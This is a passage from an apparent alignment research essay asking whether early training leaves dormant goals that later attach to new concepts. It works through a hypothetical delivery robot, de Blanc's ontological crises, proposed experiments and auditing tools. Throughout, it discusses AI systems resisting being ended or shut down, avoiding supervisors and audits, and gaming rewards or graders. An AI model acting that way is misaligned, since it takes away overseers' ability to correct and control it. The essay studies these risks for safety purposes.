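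The models seem to have already had a tendency to protect "me", which moved to a new object when they learned what "me" was. But the dialogues also specified the conditions under which the model would "end", and human writing is full of characters who don't want to end. The models may have picked up their resistance from that association. They were also choosing between options in written scenarios, which may not predict what they would do with real control over a computer.

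### An experiment that withholds the concept

All of these language models already had a general concept of the thing in question, whether a grader, a reward model or a self. They learned new facts about it, which filled in a role they could already represent. The robot's swerve formed when the network had no concept of oversight at all, and none of these experiments reproduces that situation. One that did could have four stages:

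1. Train a small language model from scratch on text about office life that leaves out anyone's authority to check or correct what a robot does.
2. Let the model steer a simulated robot, which loses points when people in blue jackets stop it, until it learns to avoid them.
3. End the rewards and teach the model about supervision through documents. These explain what supervisors do and that the people in blue jackets are supervisors, but not how robots respond to them.
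4. Test the robot with supervisors in ordinary clothes, cleaners in blue jackets, and forms of oversight with nobody present, such as a check of its logs.

The first stage is the hardest because a model can piece a concept together from related ones. Deleting every sentence about supervisors won't be enough if the text still describes parents, teachers and referees. Besides using probes, researchers could measure how many examples the model needs before it can recognise supervision. If it needs about as many as for an invented category, the concept is probably missing. They should check again after the second stage, since the model may have learned the concept from the rewards.

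They would also need a model that reads the same documents without having learned to avoid blue jackets, because Hu and colleagues' results show that documents alone can change behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoidance of supervisors in ordinary clothes rises from 10% to 40% in the first model, and from 10% to 25% in the comparison model. The effect of the earlier disposition is then

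(40 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 15 percentage points.

A third model could learn to approach blue jackets instead. If dispositions attach to later concepts, this model should start approaching supervisors in ordinary clothes after reading the same documents.

The four views lead to different expectations:

| View | Just after the documents | After further rewards for avoiding supervisors whatever they wear |
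|---|---|---|
| The concept must come first | The robot still avoids only blue jackets | It quickly learns to avoid supervisors |
| Crude goals are reinterpreted | Avoidance spreads to supervisors only if reasoning can extend a goal without rewards | Avoidance spreads, building on the old habit |
| Goals pick out objects by role | The robot avoids all supervisors and ignores cleaners in blue jackets | Little changes |
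| Early networks have no definite goals | Results vary between tests and between training runs | Behaviour settles on whatever the rewards favour |

The first row follows Wheaton's version, in which rewards connect behaviour to a concept. The bare claim that a network can't aim at what it doesn't represent implies that the model can't avoid supervisors as such before the third stage, but doesn't settle what happens afterwards. In the second row, shard theory predicts that avoidance won't spread without new rewards, while Ruthenis would expect it to spread if the model can reason about its own reactions.

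If avoidance spread at once, the second and third views could both explain it. An extra test before the documents would help separate them. The researchers could tell the model, using only concepts it already has, that people in green hats will also stop the robot. If the model starts to avoid these people without having lost points to them, its goal was probably "avoid whatever stops me" before it had any concept of supervision. If it ignores them but later avoids supervisors in ordinary clothes, the documents more likely changed what the goal was about.

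The number of cues in the second stage may matter as much as the concept. If blue jackets were the only cue, the kind of blocking Brown and Young found would probably keep the robot fixed on jackets. If dozens of unrelated cues, from badges to ringtones, preceded a stop, the robot would be in much the same position as the model that learned to exploit 47 flaws. It would then be more likely to learn what the cues have in common.

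## What happens to an early goal when the concepts change

Suppose the delivery robot at first keeps its charge light green and much later defends the building's power supply. One engineer concludes that it wanted power all along but lacked the means to get it. Another says that a new goal replaced the early one. Testing whether a disposition spreads to a later concept won't settle whether the goal is still the same, because both engineers accept that something spread.

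### A corridor with an extra cell

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes what happens when an agent defines its goal in one ontology and then adopts a better one. In one example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new world model may not include them at all. The agent can't plan until it has translated its goal into the new ontology, a problem de Blanc named an ontological crisis.

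His solution is a map φ from new states to old ones. Let U(o) be the agent's utility for an old state o, meaning a number for how desirable the state is, and let φ(o | s) be the probability that a new state s counts as o. The utility of the new state is then

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o),

where the sum runs over all the old states.

De Blanc wants the map to depend on how states behave, whatever anyone calls them. He also uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Together they offer a roundabout way to predict what an action will do. One translates the current state into old terms, applies the old model, and translates the result back. Let T₁ˣ and T₀ˣ be the new and old models' predictions for action x, and A₁ and A₀ their predictions of what the agent will observe in each state. A good pair of maps keeps the total mismatch

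Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)

small, along with the matching terms for predicting the old model from the new one. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program, started from random values, found several different maps, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. He worked out what the map does to the goal of standing at the right end. The same numbers can translate a goal he didn't consider, standing in the third of the four cells:

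| Old goal | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over exactly. The other goal now gives full value to the fourth cell, which is next to the right end as the old third cell was. It also gives about half value to the new middle cell, which is two moves from either end. No old cell was in that position, so the map splits the middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells. The agent will go to the fourth cell, but if something blocks the way, it will go to the middle cell, which was not part of its old goal.

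A programmer who wrote "stand in the third cell" may have meant third from the left, or next to the right end. These are the same cell in a four-cell corridor, so the old goal doesn't determine which was meant. The map is also least reliable at the middle cell. If the agent uses it to predict a step to the right from there, it predicts a 50% chance of reaching the right end, a 36% chance of reaching the fourth cell and a 14% chance of not moving. The step actually always leads to the fourth cell, and no map can make four cells behave like five.

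De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. When jimrandomh (2011) posted *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* on a forum, one reader replied that looking for a specific algorithm was highly premature, given how many hard philosophical problems the choice of an ontology raises. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on the order of the two models.

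The choice of measure matters more than it appears to in the corridor example. Suppose the young robot knows three states: "light on", in which it keeps running; "light off", after which it halts; and "halted". It then learns of a fourth state, in which someone has taped a green bulb over the light and the battery is empty. This looks like "light on" but leads to halting, whatever command the robot sends to its motors. If φ counts it as "light on" with probability p, the mismatch in what the robot sees is −ln p, and each motor command adds −ln(1 − p). With m commands, the total mismatch is smallest when p = 1/(1 + m). A robot with one command would therefore value the fake light half as much as a real one, and a robot with nine commands a tenth as much. The fake light's value thus depends on the number of motor commands, which has nothing to do with the robot's original goal.

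### An agent that never changes its ontology

In an online discussion of ontological crises, a reader objected that some agents can't have one. Suppose designers give an agent a fixed prior, which lists every world it can consider and how likely each one is, and state its goal as a utility function over those worlds. New evidence can only shift the agent's belief among the worlds on this list. The agent may grow increasingly confused or find a way to describe its new observations in the old terms. Either way, the utility function still applies, though perhaps no longer to what the designers meant.

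The corridor shows how this could work. Suppose the agent's prior allows only four cells, but also allows moves to fail at random. Walking from end to end takes four moves, and four cells should take only three, so the agent estimates that one move in four fails. As it walks right from the left end, it gives itself a 75% chance of being in "cell 3" when it is really in the middle cell, and an 86% chance when it is really in the fourth. It therefore values roughly the same two places as it would under de Blanc's map, even though nobody has translated its goal. It has also started to get confused, because random failures would make some trips longer than others, but every trip takes exactly four moves.

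The objection is correct about agents of this design, but it only partly applies to trained networks. Training changes a network's concepts at the same time as the parts that select its actions, and no fixed list of worlds guarantees that an old criterion will keep receiving the same input. A network with frozen parameters is closer to these agents, since all its later thoughts come from the same parameters.

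The objection helps correct one part of de Blanc's account. His agent has to stop and translate its goal, but a network always turns its input into some action, so its early goal never becomes undefined. The goal can still change in which of the new representations it responds to.

### Three readings of the charge light

De Blanc mentions that designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, because the set of possible sensory inputs stays the same when the ontology changes. He rejects this approach because designers care about the world, and a sensory signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. If the robot's criterion is a patch of green in the camera image, the criterion will survive any change of concepts, but a taped-on bulb will always fool the robot.

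Other criteria leave more room for later concepts. Three readings of the robot's early behaviour fit its first weeks equally well:

| Situation | Keep the light green | Keep the battery charged | Secure a supply of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building | Goes to the dock | Goes to the dock | Goes to the dock |
| A green bulb covers the light | Works until it stops | Goes to the dock | Goes to the dock |
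| A dock charges the battery, but the robot's light is broken | Ignores the dock | Uses the dock | Uses the dock |
| The robot gets a battery that will outlast it, with a working light | Stops visiting the dock | Stops visiting the dock | Stops visiting the dock, but still guards the supply |

The last row is needed because a far-sighted robot might guard the power supply only to keep its light on. A battery that never runs out removes that reason. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a real task with the same structure, in which a simulated mouse looks for cheese in mazes. If the cheese is always near the top-right corner during training, a mouse that heads for the corner does about as well as one that heads for the cheese.

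At least three things could settle which reading the robot ends up with: the structure of its concepts, further training, and its own reasoning.

A theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives some hope that an early concept can be recovered from later ones. It compares the hidden variables of two models, which for the robot could be the young network's model and the mature network's. Suppose both models make the same predictions about two observations, say whether the light is on and whether the motors run at full power, and each has a hidden variable that fully explains why the two go together. The young network's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the mature network's, whatever the mature variable is, if and only if each observation alone reveals the young variable's value. The paper's standard example is temperature, because any part of a gas at equilibrium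 reveals the temperature of the rest.

"Enough charge to run" passes this test as long as the light works, since either the light or the motors reveal it. However alien the mature network's concepts are, they must then contain enough information to recover that variable. But this guarantee applies only while the readings agree. Once the mature network learns about taped bulbs and broken lights, its predictions differ from the young network's.

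The approximate version of the theorem doesn't help much. Suppose the light is on half the time and wrong in 1% of cases. It then leaves only about 0.08 of a possible 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the battery has enough charge. The robot's three readings differ only in that 1%, so even a match this close doesn't distinguish them. The theorem also concerns what a network could compute, so a mature network might be able to recover the old variable without ever using it to choose an action.

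Further training can settle the matter more directly, because engineers can reward the robot only when current flows. Without such rewards, the result depends on what the network treats as similar. In the model that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents, training on one goal also gives value to other objects. Let g and h be lists of the features of a goal and another object, weighted by how readily the network learns each feature. If the agent starts without any values, the other object ends up with a share

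(h · g) / (g · g)

of the goal's value. Suppose the robot represents the light and the stored charge by patterns of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Training on the light alone would then give stored charge 0.3 of the light's value. If the two patterns have nothing in common, it would give stored charge none. However, Brown and Young's model keeps the features and their similarities fixed, so it can't describe a network that is still forming its concept of charge.

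A network that reflects on its own reactions, as the accounts of value systematization describe, could also choose an interpretation of its old goal, but it would need a standard for choosing that the old goal doesn't provide. Suppose the young robot can distinguish only four levels of charge, and values them at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Later it learns to measure its charge as a percentage p. It could give each percentage the value of its old level, and then charging from 80% to 100% would be worth nothing. It could also use p/25 + ½, which has the same average over each old level but makes every extra percent worth something. Both fit the old goal. A robot that prefers smooth goals will use the formula, but that preference has to come from something other than the old goal. If it forms late in training, the early network didn't yet contain the basis for the choice.

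### Three tests for the same goal

One test is to check whether a network keeps using the same mechanisms as it changes. Researchers have done this for skills but not for goals. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) compares a language model with three fine-tuned versions on a task that requires tracking things mentioned in a text. By moving internal activity from one model into another, the researchers found that the fine-tuned models still used the original circuit for the same job, with some extra parts. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports much the same for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Fine-tuning strengthened the existing parts of the circuit and made other parts of the network do the same work.

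*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) gives contrary evidence. In five mathematical tasks, new circuits appeared during fine-tuning, and changes in the connections between parts mattered more than changes in the parts themselves. This matters for the robot because a unit that drives it to the dock could survive intact while its input changed from the light to the charge. The same unit would then serve a different goal. New parts could also take over the old job while the original ones stopped contributing. The survival of the original parts is therefore some evidence that a goal has survived, but a goal could survive without them.

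A simpler test is whether the later goal agrees with the early one about old cases. We can apply it to the corridor goals by translating them into the new ontology and back. The right-end goal comes back unchanged. The third-cell goal started with a value of 1 for the old third cell and 0 for the second, and comes back with 0.86 and 0.13, so some of the value has shifted to the neighbouring cell. Disagreement like this can show that a goal has changed. But agreement on old cases is weak evidence that a goal hasn't changed, because all three readings of the charge light agree perfectly about the robot's first weeks, and so would an unrelated goal that happened to earn the same points.

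The remaining test is whether someone could have predicted the later goal from the early network. Brown and Young's results show that related predictions are possible. They fitted a model with one set of 57 numbers to the preferences of 298 maze agents, some of which had also trained with distracting objects in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored everything except the most recent goal fitted the agents less well.

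Those predictions used the agents' whole training history, including the second goal. They show that early training leaves traces that affect later preferences in a regular way. Establishing that a goal was dormant would also require showing that the early network determines the later goal across many different futures.

Engineers could check this by copying the robot's early network and giving the copies different kinds of later training, none of which rewards guarding the power supply. They would do the same with a second network that learned to drive without a charge light. Suppose 60% of the light-following copies guard the power supply after training in offices and 58% after training in hospitals, compared with 12% and 10% of the other copies. The early network then changes the rate by 48 percentage points, and the later training changes it by 2. If instead 60% of each network's copies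 guarded the power supply after training in offices and 10% after training in hospitals, the later training would explain the whole difference.

Predictability is the most useful of these tests for deciding whether a goal was dormant, but it is not enough by itself. A newborn whose parents are both musicians may be likely to want a career in music later, but does not have that ambition yet. For a goal to have been present early, the network must also have been using it to select actions, and new information must be enough to produce the later behaviour without new rewards.

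### Which claims about dormant goals survive

The stuff-minimising robot from *Risks from Learned Optimization* passes the test easily, because correcting its belief about cleaning is enough to change its behaviour. Its goal is dormant in the full sense, although "misdirected" might be a better word, since the goal was active all along.

Carlsmith's coin collector has a goal about coins early on, but it is harder to defend the claim that it already has the goal of getting coins over all time. If the young agent already gives up coins now for more coins in a later episode, it has at least the start of a long-term goal, and what it learns about training only changes how it pursues that goal. If it has never represented anything beyond the current episode, its goal doesn't yet determine how much later coins matter, and training or reflection still has to settle that.

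Role-defined goals also survive in a limited form. The late copy of OpenAI's o3 had a disposition to please graders before it read what its own grader preferred, but it did not yet want list comprehensions, the style that some of its documents described. If later learning splits the role of grader, the claim that the goal survives also becomes doubtful, because whatever the model then pursues is partly a new goal.

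The delivery robot didn't secretly want power from the start, because its early network used the light to choose actions and had no representation of a power supply. "Secure power" describes its behavior in the first weeks no better than "keep the light green", so something later had to determine which goal it ended up with. This holds even if early networks have definite goals, because the robot could definitely have wanted the light without wanting power.

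An observer could still correctly predict that the same robot will come to guard the power supply, without assuming it had an early goal about resources. If its goal is to keep its light green for as long as possible, learning how buildings work may be enough to make it do so. For safety, this forecast may matter more than the correct description of the early network. But the forecast depends on the early goal surviving, reaching far into the future and guiding planning, and a robot that merely drives towards green lights meets none of these conditions.

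The robot's swerve away from the stop button is the weakest case. If the swerve is a habit, learning about oversight won't change it. If it serves a goal of staying in motion, the robot might later resist remote shutdowns for the same reason, and it would then be pursuing the old goal with better information. Resistance to oversight itself, including audits that never stop the robot, would have to come from further training or a new generalisation. Having lost points to supervisors might make that generalisation more likely, but so would many other early experiences.

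One experimental result doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. Hu and colleagues trained models on documents about a reward-gaming Claude, which had a lasting effect that became clear only after the models received new rewards. By the stricter standard, this is a dormant susceptibility. We would need evidence that the models were already choosing some actions to get reward before calling it a dormant goal.

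### What an auditor could find early on

An auditor with a copy of the early network can do more than look for suspicious goals. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* imagines tools that can read and edit what a network knows, including by adding or removing concepts, but can't touch the rest of the network. Such tools wouldn't reveal a goal directly, but they would let the auditor give the early network the missing knowledge without any rewards, and then watch what it does:

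| What is there early | What the auditor finds | Effect of adding the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A finished goal and a faulty world model | A representation of the goal's object that drives choices | Behaviour changes at once, in a predictable direction |
| A goal that picks out its object by role | A representation of the description, such as "what the light indicates" | Behaviour follows the new information, and changes again if the information does |
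| A crude goal about the light | A light detector that feeds into planning | Behaviour changes only where the knowledge helps to keep the light on |
| Habits without a single goal | Several detectors, each tied to its own response | Little changes, or the results differ from test to test |

If an early goal is crude, even a perfect inspection won't reveal a later goal of securing power, because the later goal doesn't exist yet. An auditor can only list the goals that could develop from the early one and estimate how likely each is. An inspector who finds nothing about resources in an early network has ruled out one kind of dormant goal, but has learned much less about which goals the network will end up with. Nobody can yet edit a network's knowledge precisely, so for now an auditor would have to teach a language model through documents and a robot through demonstrations without rewards,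 and either method could change more than the knowledge.

Comparing saved copies of the network would help to separate the remaining possibilities. The auditor needs to know when the network first represents charge, when that representation begins to affect the choice of dock, and whether the parts of the network that used to respond to the light are still involved. Those parts should gradually start taking their input from the representation of charge if the old goal was reinterpreted, while other parts should take over if a new goal formed. If charge already affected the robot's choices in the earliest copies, the goal was present before anyone noticed it.

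Existing tools can do part of this. *Crosscoding Through Time* describes several saved copies of a language model with one shared list of features, so that researchers can recognise the same feature at different stages of training. It then estimates how much switching off each feature would harm each copy's grammar, and expresses the effects as shares that add up to 1 across the copies. In Pythia-1B, a preposition detector had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion words or word pieces, so it became important for this task only late. A detector for the word piece "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it mattered early, hardly at all in the middle, and again at the end.

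The second pattern could mislead auditors, because someone who examined only the middle copy would have judged that feature irrelevant to the task. The pattern isn't evidence of a dormant goal, since the feature detects part of a word, and a feature's share can also fall because its effect was larger in the other copies. Similar comparisons could include a network trained on one goal after another. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes how the same method can follow a feature's direction through a series of tasks, which would show whether a light detector was turning into something else.

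The method is least reliable early in training, the period that matters most to the dispute about order. Features from very early copies of a model are often hard for people to interpret, and the estimates of their effects are approximate. Researchers may also mistake a feature that tracks something else for a familiar human concept. Comparing three copies of a model with a billion parameters took about 12 hours on one high-end chip, so following a large model at close intervals would take a lot of computing time.

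LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* points out that a change of ontology could go unnoticed until something goes wrong. To investigate afterwards, developers will need copies of the network saved before the change, when there was no sign of a problem. Without those copies, they could still study the network's current goal, but they couldn't run the branching test or add the later knowledge to the early network.
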